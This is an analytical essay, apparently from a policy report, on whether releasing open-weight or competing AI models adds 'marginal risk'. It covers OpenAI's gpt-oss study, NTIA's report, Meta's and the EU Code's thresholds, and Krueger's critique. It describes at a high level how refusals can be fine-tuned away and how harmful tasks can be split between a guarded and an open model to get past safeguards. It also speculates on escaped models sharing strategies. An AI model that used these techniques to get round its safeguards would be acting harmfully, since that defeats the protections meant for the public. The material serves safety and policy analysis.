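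Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases and reached different conclusions. They judged the risk to be low when attackers use AI to find weaknesses in software. Attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same tools with better access to their own systems, and the team knew of no evidence that anyone had succeeded with an open model. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged the risk to be considerable. Photo-editing software could already produce such images, but open models let someone fine-tune a version for a particular victim and pass it on to people with no technical skill. Many of these models run on an ordinary laptop, where no developer can enforce a filter.

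The conclusion about software weaknesses depended on the assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. That was reasonable in February 2024, but by August 2026 OpenAI's Astra had come close to the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, so a developer who cites the conclusion today needs to recheck the assumption.

The framework's baseline is a world without open models, so it measures what they add as a group, while a developer usually wants to know what one model adds. Suppose that open models raise the number of successful scams of some kind from 100 to 150 a year, and that twenty similar models are available. Removing any one of them would probably leave the total close to 150, so each model adds almost none of the 50 extra scams. A developer who uses the framework to defend one more release has to say whether it is reporting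 the effect of the group or of the single model.

Kapoor and colleagues do not offer the framework as a complete method for deciding on a release. It has no way to weigh risks against benefits, or to count what people lose if a developer keeps a model closed. It covers only kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of, and it leaves out scenarios in which AI systems take control.

### The US government's report on open weights

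The US government adopted the idea in the same year. An executive order had called for a report on open-weight models, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, wrote it. As NTIA's *Background* chapter explains, the report counts a risk as marginal only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is greater for large open-weight models than for large closed ones.
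- It is greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines.
- It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those already released.

These conditions suit the question NTIA had to answer, which was whether the government should restrict open models in particular. If open and closed models pose the same risk, that risk is no reason to treat open models more strictly, however large it is. It may still be a good reason to regulate both. NTIA warned against misreading the definition to mean that a developer can justify releasing a dangerous open model by pointing to others that are just as dangerous.

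Most of those who commented on the subject supported a marginal analysis. Some were companies with an interest in open models, such as Meta, which asked NTIA to compare open models with both closed models and older technology. Databricks, a software company, argued that open weights should be allowed "even at the frontier level". But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which has no such interest, also thought marginal risk was important.

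NTIA concluded in its *Recommendations* that there was too little evidence on marginal risk either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever restricting them. It recommended that the government collect evidence, choose indicators for each risk, and decide in advance what level of each indicator would make it consider acting. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* summarises the advice as no restrictions "at this time".

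NTIA recognised a weakness in this approach. Researchers mostly study models after their release, so the evidence that would justify keeping a model closed might appear only after people have downloaded it. The agency's partial solution was to use closed models as an early warning. Open models will probably be able to do later what the best closed models can do now, and the government can use the interval, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway", to prepare.

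### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger gpt-oss model. Other developers of open-weight models had estimated the possible harm from how often their models refused unsafe requests. Those rates were measured on the models as released, and attackers can train the refusals away.

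To simulate an attack, OpenAI therefore trained versions of gpt-oss to stop refusing, and then to be as good as possible at either biology or hacking, using its most effective in-house methods. The team assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not have built such a model from scratch. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's general abilities did not suffer. The team did not train gpt-oss to be better at improving AI systems, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought it was far from the High threshold for that danger and unlikely to get much closer with a little extra training.

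OpenAI compared the results with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It also tested Perplexity Deep Research, which is apparently based on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much web browsing improves an open model. The closed reference model was o3, which OpenAI had assessed as below High in both biology and cybersecurity. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests.

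#### Biology

OpenAI ran four biology evaluations of its own. They cover practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, errors in laboratory protocols, open-ended questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, and the diagnosis of experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped with four more. The fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with the other models as follows:

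| Evaluation | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 1 point better | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in protocols (ProtocolQA) | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Open-ended weapons questions | worse | no clear difference from any of the three |
| Failed experiments (TroubleshootingBench) | worse | significantly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | about equal | about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |

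The released model scored zero on the open-ended questions because it refused to answer them. The fine-tuned model scored above the level of human experts, which OpenAI puts at about 20%. It still fell short of the expert level of 54% at finding errors in protocols, even though the team had built training data specifically for that skill.

The lead on TroubleshootingBench is the hardest result to reconcile with the claim that gpt-oss added little. Experts based the questions on protocols that they had used in the laboratory and that can't be found online, so a model can't look up the answers. The unmodified gpt-oss was also significantly ahead of the other open models, so the extra training doesn't explain the lead. But the set that OpenAI used to compare models with experts has only 52 questions. If two models both scored 40% on a test of that size, the 95% margin of error on the difference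 between them would be about 19 points in an unpaired comparison. The result is good evidence that gpt-oss was better at this skill, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

Comparisons with the open models were also unequal. The team fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, because it lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model. Suppose gpt-oss scores 40% as released and 48% after fine-tuning, while a rival scores 39% as released. If fine-tuning would also raise the rival by 8 points, gpt-oss adds 1 point to what an attacker can achieve. If the rival would gain only 2 points, gpt-oss adds 7. The published comparison would show a 9-point lead in both cases. Wallace and colleagues note that this underestimates the rivals, so the comparison errs on the side of caution by overstating what gpt-oss adds.

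The team had also removed some dangerous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets. This made little difference, since the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose developers had not cut the biology data this way. So this kind of filtering does not seem to be an easy way for open-weight developers to keep a generally capable model from learning dangerous biology.

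#### Cybersecurity

The team tested cybersecurity skills with contest puzzles that require breaking into a deliberately insecure program, and with five simulated networks that require a longer chain of steps. Fine-tuning raised the score on professional-level puzzles by less than the measurement uncertainty. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on the puzzles. On the simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored 0% unless the team gave it hints.

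Other ways of getting more out of the model added at most four percentage points. Letting it try again helps, but the team estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker can make that many attempts when searching published code for weaknesses, but making them against a live system would probably attract attention.

Every model failed on the simulated networks, so the zeros can't be used to tell which model is more capable. They are still direct evidence of inability. The networks were simpler than those of real companies, so a model that can't get through them without hints is unlikely to manage a real attack on its own. In most failures, the model wasted time, misused its tools and gave up too early, problems that have little to do with hacking. This helps to explain why specialised training made so little difference, but it also means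 that general progress in AI agents could fix these problems without anyone training a model to hack.

The team compared gpt-oss with existing open models only in biology. In cybersecurity, it compared gpt-oss only with o3, so the study offers no evidence on how much better gpt-oss was at hacking than models people could already download. OpenAI did not need that evidence because it thought even the best released models were well below its High capability threshold.

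#### The conclusion OpenAI drew

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not significantly advance the frontier, and they described the marginal risk as small. They say the findings contributed to the decision to release the model. OpenAI also considered other evidence, and its internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High capability level in either field.

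OpenAI stated the comparison with open models in more than one way. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, dated 5 August 2025, OpenAI asks whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models and answers "no", because on most evaluations at least one existing open model came near to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without any fine-tuning of its own. Another version of the card states more cautiously that on most evaluations another open model already scored "at or near" gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues make the second claim about the released model without browsing and describe the fine-tuned model as generally the most capable of the open ones, so the cautious wording fits their results better.

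### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked METR and other outside experts to comment on the method before the release. METR (2025) describes the task as intentionally narrow. It reviewed whether the experiments could show that an attacker might fine-tune gpt-oss to High capability. It did not assess the model's overall abilities or the merits of releasing it. OpenAI wanted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft study and the published one.

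METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. For example, it added training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, and it reran every model on a corrected version of that test after an earlier version had overestimated their performance. METR cared about ProtocolQA because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on OpenAI's other three biology evaluations, so a mistake on this test could have affected whether OpenAI classed a model as High.

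By METR's count, OpenAI fully carried out five of the six urgent recommendations. The other was to publish clear criteria for calling a model High, such as which expert baselines it would have to exceed. OpenAI first replied that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them, so outsiders can't check whether it kept to them.

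The study's "worst case" is also narrower than it sounds. METR says OpenAI did not ask it to consider actors with more resources than the imagined attacker. For example, a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, and an attacker could then build on that model without paying for the retraining.

### Below a closed model, or close to the open ones

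The study's comparison with o3 is a predecessor argument. OpenAI had found that o3 was below the High threshold, and gpt-oss was generally no more capable than o3 even after fine-tuning, so gpt-oss should be below High too. This argument is about what gpt-oss can do, and would be just as strong if no other open model existed. The comparison with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen is an availability argument. It supports only the claim that gpt-oss adds little to what attackers can already download, and would support that claim equally well if all four models were dangerous.

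Suppose instead that a new open-weight model is well below o3 in capability but far above every other open model. The comparison with o3 would suggest that its capability is tolerable, but its release would still add a lot to what people can download. The case for gpt-oss was fairly strong because the arguments from o3 and from other open models both roughly held, and because OpenAI also tested directly for High capability.

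The argument from o3 has some gaps. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored a point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and about the same on SecureBio's tests, so it was not below o3 everywhere. Outsiders also don't know how far o3 was from the High threshold, and its results against human experts suggest that the distance was not large in biology. If the distance is small, a modest error in the comparison could matter.

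A mistake about an open-weight model is also harder to correct than one about a closed model. If someone had discovered a month after release that o3 could do more than OpenAI thought, the company could have added filters or shut it off, but it can't do either for copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded. An open-weight developer therefore needs a wider safety margin than a closed one, given the same evidence about capability.

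Wallace and colleagues say that because nobody can recall an open model, they gave more weight to differential harm, meaning what the model adds to existing technology, than OpenAI had in earlier releases. This makes sense for the comparison models, because people who have downloaded DeepSeek R1 will keep it whatever OpenAI does. But it doesn't make absolute risk less important. If anything, absolute risk is more worrying when nobody can reverse a release, and Wallace and colleagues say that developers should consider both absolute risk and differential harm.

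They also used the version of o3 without refusals to represent the most that an attacker could get from a closed model by tricking it into answering, or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. That version is less suited to this second role. If the real o3 blocks some of those attempts, attackers get less from it than the version without refusals provides, so using that version as the baseline understates what the new model adds. This is the opposite of the cautious error in the comparison with open models. The version without refusals is the right choice for the predecessor argument, which depends on what o3 is capable of.

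Open-weight developers may not be able to rely on either the o3 comparison or the direct test for High capability for long. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. They suggest looking for ways to make models resist harmful fine-tuning, and investing in society's defences against biological and cyber threats. Without such protections, a developer whose model is above the threshold would have only the availability argument left.

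### Meta's "uniquely enable" threshold

In its February 2025 framework, Meta built the availability argument into its definition of a dangerous model by treating a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

Suppose that in January one company publishes the weights of the first model that enables a small group to make a known pathogen. Under a test like Meta's, that model is critical. In March a second company finishes an equally capable model. Attackers can already download the first, so the second doesn't uniquely enable anything and stays below the threshold. A model's classification therefore depends on release order as well as capability, and a single careless release lowers the classification of every equivalent model that follows.

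Comparing a new model with one already available is a defensible way to measure marginal risk, because the new model may well add little. The comparison becomes a problem when it is used to decide whether a model is dangerous at all. A developer with a model above the threshold would presumably consider safeguards, stricter security or keeping the model closed. If an equivalent model is already available, this test gives the developer no reason to consider any of them.

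A test based only on whether a scenario is possible also ignores how likely it is. In the earlier example, novices completed 5% of the tasks needed for a biological weapon with the tools of 2023 and 32% with the new model. If one of them could just about have succeeded in 2023, the new model doesn't uniquely enable success, even though it makes success far more likely. OpenAI's High threshold avoids this problem because a model can reach it by significantly increasing an existing risk. Kapoor and colleagues likewise ask how much risk open models add, and a model that makes an existing crime much easier can add a lot.

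### How soon a closed model's capability becomes available

The availability argument depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones, because a developer can't cite an open-weight model as an alternative until it exists. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in May 2026. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

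At that pace, if a company releases a closed model with a new hacking ability in January, an open-weight model will have a similar ability between May and August. From then on, any developer can argue that releasing another one adds little risk. The closed model's safeguards matter most before then, when they may be all that prevents the public from using the ability for attacks. NTIA's runway is the same few months, which is very little time for a government to gather evidence, agree on a threshold and act. An open equivalent could easily appear before the EU Code requires the first six-monthly update to the closed model's Model Report.

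These figures are averages, so a developer can't use them as evidence about a particular skill. An open model might match a closed one at programming after four months and still be a year behind at diagnosing failed experiments. To show that a dangerous capability is already available, the developer has to test a specific downloadable model for it, as OpenAI did in biology. Saying that an equivalent "will soon exist anyway" is a forecast, and if every developer relied on it, their own releases would make it come true.

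If open-weight developers released only models that added nothing to those already downloadable, open models would fall further behind closed ones as closed models improved. The lag is only a few months, so developers must regularly release models that advance the open frontier. The first company to match a given closed model can't point to an open equivalent, so it needs an inability argument or has to claim that people can already get the capability from the closed model. That claim is often weak, because closed models have filters and their developers can ban users. Once the first open model is out, every later developer can point to it and make a much stronger argument.

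An open model that is only as capable as existing ones may still increase the risk, for example if it reaches people who would not have used the others or is used together with them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They measured marginal risk only by test scores, and they note that models may also differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune and how often they make things up.

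### The security exemption in the EU Code

The EU Code's security exemption also rests on the availability argument. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a model is exempt if its capabilities "are inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The exemption applies to all of Commitment 6, which covers unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft.

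The word "inferior" narrows the exemption. A model exactly as capable as the best open-weight model doesn't qualify, whereas equal scores are enough for the Code's "similarly safe or safer" test. But the commitment doesn't specify whether a model has to be inferior in every capability or only overall. If a closed model were weaker than the best open model at almost everything but better at designing viruses, someone who stole it would gain a capability they couldn't get by downloading an open one. Developers are meant to interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing the most serious risks, so the sensible reading is that this model is not exempt.

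On that reading the exemption is reasonable for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. It is less convincing for unauthorised access, because an intruder might tamper with a model that a hospital or a bank relies on, and a better model elsewhere would not make that less harmful.

If open models are about four months behind closed ones, the exemption will apply to many closed models within their first year of use. Developers could then stop protecting them under this commitment while customers still depend on them. The exemption has no waiting period, and the open-weight model that triggers it can come from any developer, including one that has not signed the Code.

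The exemption covers only security. Before releasing a model, an open-weight developer that has signed the Code must still determine that the model's risks are acceptable. Its safeguards must also be robust enough for the way it plans to distribute the model, which may include withstanding fine-tuning attacks. One measure the Code suggests is keeping the parameters private at first and widening access in stages. If a little extra training removes a model's refusals, as it did with gpt-oss, the developer can't rely on them to meet the requirement. It would have to show that the model is incapable of the harm, find safeguards that survive fine-tuning, or keep the parameters private.

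## When an equally capable model still adds risk

The availability argument assumes that the people who misuse a new model would otherwise have used the reference model and done as much harm with it. Capability tests can't show whether this is true, because it depends on what attackers know, what they can run and how they combine their tools. The assumption hardly makes sense for accidents and loss of control, since the people who get hurt weren't looking for a dangerous model.

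### Attackers who would not have used the existing model

Williams and colleagues consider a company that lowers its safeguards against misuse to the level of an equally capable competitor's. They give three conditions for the total risk to stay the same:

- Attackers know about the competitor's model.
- They can switch to it with little difficulty.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

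A developer may cite an existing model to argue that an equally capable new one adds no risk. This holds only if attackers know of the existing model, can always switch to it easily, and would gain no advantage from using both. The first two conditions are questionable, and the third is unlikely to be met.

Suppose 100 people want to carry out attacks and need a model's help, but only 20 of them can find and run the existing open-weight model. A better-known company then releases an equally capable model that is easier to install, and 60 of the 100 can use it. The number of people with help triples if those 60 include the original 20, and quadruples to 80 if the two groups don't overlap. A comparison of the two models' capabilities would not show this increase.

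The number of successful attacks may rise by less than the number of people helped. Someone who couldn't find or run the existing model is probably less skilled than someone who could. If 5 of the original 20 succeed and 2 of the 40 newcomers do, successful attacks rise from 5 to 7, a 40% increase, even though the new model is no more capable than the old one.

Williams and colleagues point out that information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public, so attackers may not realise that a suitable model already exists. Attackers might instead try a famous but less capable model, so its safeguards matter more than a comparison of capabilities would suggest. Switching models is usually easy, but moving from a closed model to an open one can require hardware and technical skill that a novice lacks.

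There is a little evidence about what real attackers do when a model refuses to help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The wider effort seemed to involve at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones. This looks like the substitution that the availability argument assumes, though the user still relied on ChatGPT to edit the reports.

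A few months later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reported the opposite behaviour. Two groups of accounts that probably originated in China used ChatGPT to write propaganda about American technology policy. They had to disguise their location to reach it, although they could have downloaded capable Chinese models. OpenAI says it can't determine why they chose ChatGPT. So even people who have an alternative don't always use it, and these operators were presumably better informed than most novices. OpenAI sees only what happens on its own service, so its reports can't show how often attackers succeed with something else after leaving ChatGPT or without ever trying it.

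### Using two models together

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested whether an attacker could do more with two models than with either alone. It paired capable models that refuse harmful requests with weaker open models that mostly comply. The capable model did the difficult but harmless-looking part of a task, and the weaker model did the easy part that made the result harmful. In some experiments a person divided the task, and in others the weaker model did so by generating related harmless tasks and using the capable model's solutions.

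| Task | Models | Better of the two alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a deliberate security flaw | Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| The same | Claude 3 Opus, Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |
| Scripts for hacking | Claude 3 Opus, Mixtral 8x7B | 11% | 22% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion | 2% | 30% |

To check whether the gain came just from splitting up the task, the team also had single models do both parts where possible. This helped much less. On the programs with security flaws, for example, Llama 2 70B's score rose only from 2% to 3%.

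The exact rates are uncertain because a language model wrote the programming tasks and GPT-4 judged the results. Judging errors are unlikely to explain the rise from 3% to 43%, but they could account for part of the smaller gains. The team also made little effort to trick the capable models into complying, and on some tasks that might have worked better than combining models.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tested attacks that combine a guarded model with a small open one, using newer models and 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. Tricking it into answering raised the score to at most 19%, while combining it with the open model raised the score to between 45% and 51%, depending on the method. For some less guarded models, tricks worked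 about as well as combining models. Strong refusals therefore seem to make combining models more useful to an attacker, compared with the alternatives.

The rise from 1.3% overstates the gain over what an attacker could already do, since an attacker could get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. Brown and colleagues also kept only questions that weak open models usually got wrong, because web searches and open models were already enough to solve most existing misuse tests. Only about 1% of the candidate questions passed all their filters. On the easier tasks in existing tests, a closed model adds little even when combined with an open model, as we would expect from the availability argument.

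Both studies combined a strong model with a weaker one, so they don't directly show what happens when an attacker has two equally capable models. A second copy of the same model would add nothing, because the gain comes from differences between models. But two models with equal average scores can still differ a lot.

A new model that is no more capable on average than an existing one can still add risk if it is good at different things. Suppose an attack has two independent steps. The existing model completes the first with probability 80% and the second with probability 20%, and the new model's probabilities are reversed. Either model alone has a 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, chance of completing the attack. An attacker who uses each model for the step it does best has a 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, chance, which is four times as high.

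A weak new model can also make a stronger existing one more dangerous. In the experiment with flawed programs, Claude 3 Opus reached a 4% success rate when combined with Llama 2 13B, and 43% with the larger Llama 2 70B. An open-weight developer therefore can't conclude that its model is harmless just because a much better closed model is already available. If no existing open model does the complementary work equally well, the new one may let attackers do something they couldn't do before. Jones and colleagues recommend testing models in combination and repeating the tests as new models appear.

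Attackers already use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. Another group used ChatGPT for phishing and asked it to research what else they could automate with DeepSeek. OpenAI did not measure how much the combinations helped, so the evidence for large gains still comes from experiments.

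### Accidents grow with use

Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain is not looking for the model that gives the worst advice, so the existence of a more dangerous product does not reduce the harm from a safer one.

Suppose two equally capable models each handle 100 million conversations about health a year. The careful company's model causes serious harm in one conversation per million and the careless company's model in ten per million, so together they cause 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 cases a year. If the careful company then lowers its safeguards to match its competitor's, the total rises to 2,000, even though nobody has switched models and neither model has become more capable. Williams and colleagues expect this pattern for bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and the mental health problems sometimes called "AI psychosis".

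The effect of releasing another model depends on how much extra use it creates. Suppose a new model handles 60 million conversations a year, 40 million of which would otherwise have gone to the careless company's model. If both models cause harm in ten cases per million conversations, those 40 million add no harm, but the 20 million extra conversations add 200 cases. The extra conversations may also prevent some harm, for example if people would otherwise have had no medical advice. A developer who wants to count that benefit needs evidence for it, which a comparison of capabilities doesn't provide.

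More deployments can also cause harm that no single conversation reveals. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated a job market with real CVs and job descriptions. If 20 employers each interviewed a quarter of the applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer instead ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. But if the models make the same mistake about someone, each additional employer that adopts one removes another chance that person might have had.

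### Several models that could escape control

For loss of control, the number of models matters even if nobody uses the new one for anything bad. Williams and colleagues note that if one risky model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second could double the probability. With n models that fail independently, each with probability p, the chance of at least one event is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1%, this is about 2.0% for two models and 9.6% for ten. But if either all the models fail or none does, the chance stays at 1% however many there are. The middle column of the table assumes that half of each model's risk comes from a flaw they all share.

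| Models | Independent failures | Half the risk shared | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.4% | 1.0% |

The marginal risk of a new model therefore depends heavily on whether it would fail for the same reasons as the existing ones. Nobody has measured this for loss of control, but researchers have for ordinary mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies.

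*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Across 568 questions, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. However, models that share errors don't always all fail together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

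These results suggest that different models' failures are unlikely to be fully independent or to overlap completely. They are weak evidence about loss of control, since a model can give a wrong answer about Colombian law for reasons unrelated to whether it would resist its developer. Companies that use similar training methods could plausibly produce models with similar flaws, but we can only guess how similar those flaws would be.

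If different models' failures are independent, each release adds nearly as much risk as the first. If the failures coincide, a new release adds almost no risk, but a company also can't rely on another company's model to catch its own model's misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues also raise the possibility that several escaped models might amplify one another's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies. The total risk could then be higher than the figures for independent models.

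### Krueger's objections and the replies

The AI researcher David Krueger thinks marginal risk is mostly an excuse. In *Marginal Risk is BS*, he imagines a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses and has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its managers learn that another laboratory is just as careless. Krueger says this obviously doesn't make their conduct acceptable, and that people don't normally excuse killing by pointing out that others are reckless too. He grants that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but doubts that many people would accept it when everyone's lives are at risk.

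The moral point is sound, but the example isn't an argument against measuring marginal risk. One such laboratory has about an 11% chance of causing a pandemic within a year, and two together have about a 21% chance, so the marginal risk of either is about 10 percentage points, which is plainly unacceptable. Krueger's objection has more force when the marginal risk is close to zero because the harm would happen anyway, as with the asbestos mines that Williams and colleagues describe.

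Krueger also objects that the reasoning discourages cooperation. Suppose two companies offer equally dangerous closed models, and attackers need only one of them to carry out ten attacks a year. If one company withdraws its model, the attackers can use the other to carry out the same ten attacks, so the attacks stop only if both companies withdraw. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, and both models stay on the market. Krueger says he is criticising the policy of accepting this reasoning, rather than individual companies' decisions. The objection is weaker if the existing model is open-weight, because the companies can't recall it even if they agree to.

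Krueger also objects that a developer that isn't allowed to increase risk by 5% in one release could make five smaller releases in the same period. A limit on the increase per month would prevent this, but he hasn't seen anybody propose one. He adds that increases from different developers accumulate, so ten companies that each add 1% in a month raise the total by 10%. This is correct if the increases are separate. If all ten companies give the same attackers the same new ability, the total may rise by only about 1%. A limit for each company would have to account for this overlap, or regulators could limit the total instead.

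One commenter replied to Krueger that nobody justifies building advanced AI in terms of marginal risk, and that developers build it because they believe their participation improves the odds of a good future. Krueger answered that he was criticizing the use of marginal risk as an institutional standard, not individuals' reasons for their work. The company frameworks that take competitors' models into account are evidence that companies do use it as a standard, whatever their founders' reasons for entering the field.

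Another reply addressed Krueger's rough estimate that one developer's marginal risk is the total divided by the number of frontier developers. The commenter imagined three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed decides the outcome, because if its AI is well aligned, it prevents later disasters. Each developer has only a 10% chance of aligning its AI well enough. The chance of catastrophe is then:

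- 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% with one developer
- (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 = 86.4% with two
- (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 ≈ 89.3% with three

The third developer adds only about 2.9 percentage points, far less than a third of the total, because the other two would probably have caused the catastrophe anyway. Krueger conceded that his estimate was too naive, that catastrophes with several possible causes are often overdetermined in this way, and that developers' risks are correlated because they use similar technology.

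But he added that the simple estimate is more accurate when the risks are smaller, and the commenter's own formula confirms this. If each developer has a 1% chance of building such an AI instead of 80%, the total risk with three developers is about 2.7%. The third developer contributes about 0.9 percentage points, almost exactly a third of the total. So whether a new developer's contribution is negligible depends on the absolute risk from the others, which the comparison was supposed to make it unnecessary to know.

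Even in the commenter's original scenario, a small share of the total risk is still a large risk. In a world of eight billion people, an extra 2.9 percentage points of extinction risk is an expected loss of about 230 million lives. The commenter didn't defend that outcome, and agreed that a marginal calculation ignores both the possibility of coordination and the greater chance that somebody defects when more parties are involved. Krueger said that with risks this high, even a selfish developer would have little reason to go first. The hard part would then be reaching an agreement, since nobody would gain much by breaking it.

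### Where the availability argument holds

The availability argument holds for misuse if the same people can use either model and easily substitute one for the other, nobody can withdraw the reference model, and using both brings no gain over using one. For example, a little-known company might release an open-weight model very similar to one that attackers already use. If the new model runs on the same hardware, costs about as much to use, and fails at the same dangerous tasks, its release would probably make little difference to anyone planning an attack.

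A developer can compare the hardware, cost and skill that each model requires, and watch whether novices can install and use them. These checks would supplement comparisons such as OpenAI's for gpt-oss, which measured marginal risk only by test scores. It is harder to find out which models attackers have heard of, so a famous developer should assume that its release will reach people who ignored the existing model.

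To test whether a new model adds risk when combined with others, the developer can see which dangerous tasks testers complete using every relevant model already available, then add the new model and repeat the test. Suppose the testers complete 40 of 100 tasks with the existing models and 40 with the new model alone, but 48 with all of them. Comparing the new model alone with the existing ones would show no increase, even though attackers who can use the whole set could complete eight more tasks. The testers need comparable time and practice in both rounds, or the developer could mistake the testers' improvement for an effect of the new model.

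## How permitted increases add up over successive releases

A developer who compares a new model with an earlier one has to allow some increase in capability, because no test can show that two models are exactly equal. If each model may exceed the one before it by a margin d, the k-th new model may exceed the original by as much as k × d. With a margin of 5 percentage points, ten releases can raise the success rate on a set of dangerous tasks from 40% to 90%, even though each model passes its comparison with the previous one.

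The danger can grow faster than the scores. Take the attack with five independent steps, in which a novice using the original model has a 40% chance of completing each step:

| New releases | Chance at each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1% |
| 1 | 45% | 2% |
| 5 | 65% | 12% |
| 9 | 85% | 44% |
| 10 | 90% | 59% |

The first release adds less than 1 percentage point to the chance of a successful attack and the tenth adds about 15, although the margin is the same for both. A developer that has justified a margin for one comparison therefore can't assume that the same margin is justified for the next.

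A proper non-inferiority test slows the rise in capability across releases, because a model that is 5 points better than its reference passes only about one time in 20. But a model that is 2 points better has an 80% chance of passing if the developer uses 3,300 tasks. Ten successive releases, each 2 points better than the last, raise the score by 20 points.

### When developers cite one another

Under a 5-point margin, a company that releases two models a year and compares each with its own previous one can raise its score by at most 10 points a year. It would need at least five years to go from 40% to 90%. If five companies each release two models a year, and each may compare its models with the best on the market, scores can rise by the same 50 points in one year. These are the largest increases the rule permits, and the actual pace depends on research. But a rule that permits 50 points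 a year is unlikely to slow any company down.

This matters more for the availability argument than for the predecessor argument, because a developer rarely has the evidence to show that a competitor's model was safe.

Safeguards can weaken gradually in the same way. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, in which each company judges its own small relaxation to be harmless and nobody notices the total. If six companies each face 100 attempts at misuse a year and stop 99 of them, six attempts succeed. If one company then relaxes its filters and lets a second attempt through, the total rises to seven. If the other five follow, it reaches twelve, although no company added more than one. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the developer it cites would not prevent this, because the promise sets no minimum.

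### The sum on a real index

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough measure of how small the steps between real models are. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model. In its data of 1 September 2026, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126.2, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 161.7. The record rose by 35.5 points in just over three years.

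The record rose in 16 steps, counting only the best model released on any one day. The median step was 2.0 points, and 13 of the 16 were smaller than 3 points. A rule that allowed each model to exceed the previous record by up to 3 points would have stopped only GPT-5.5 Pro and two of OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1. The 13 steps it would have allowed add up to 19.7 points, almost the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025).

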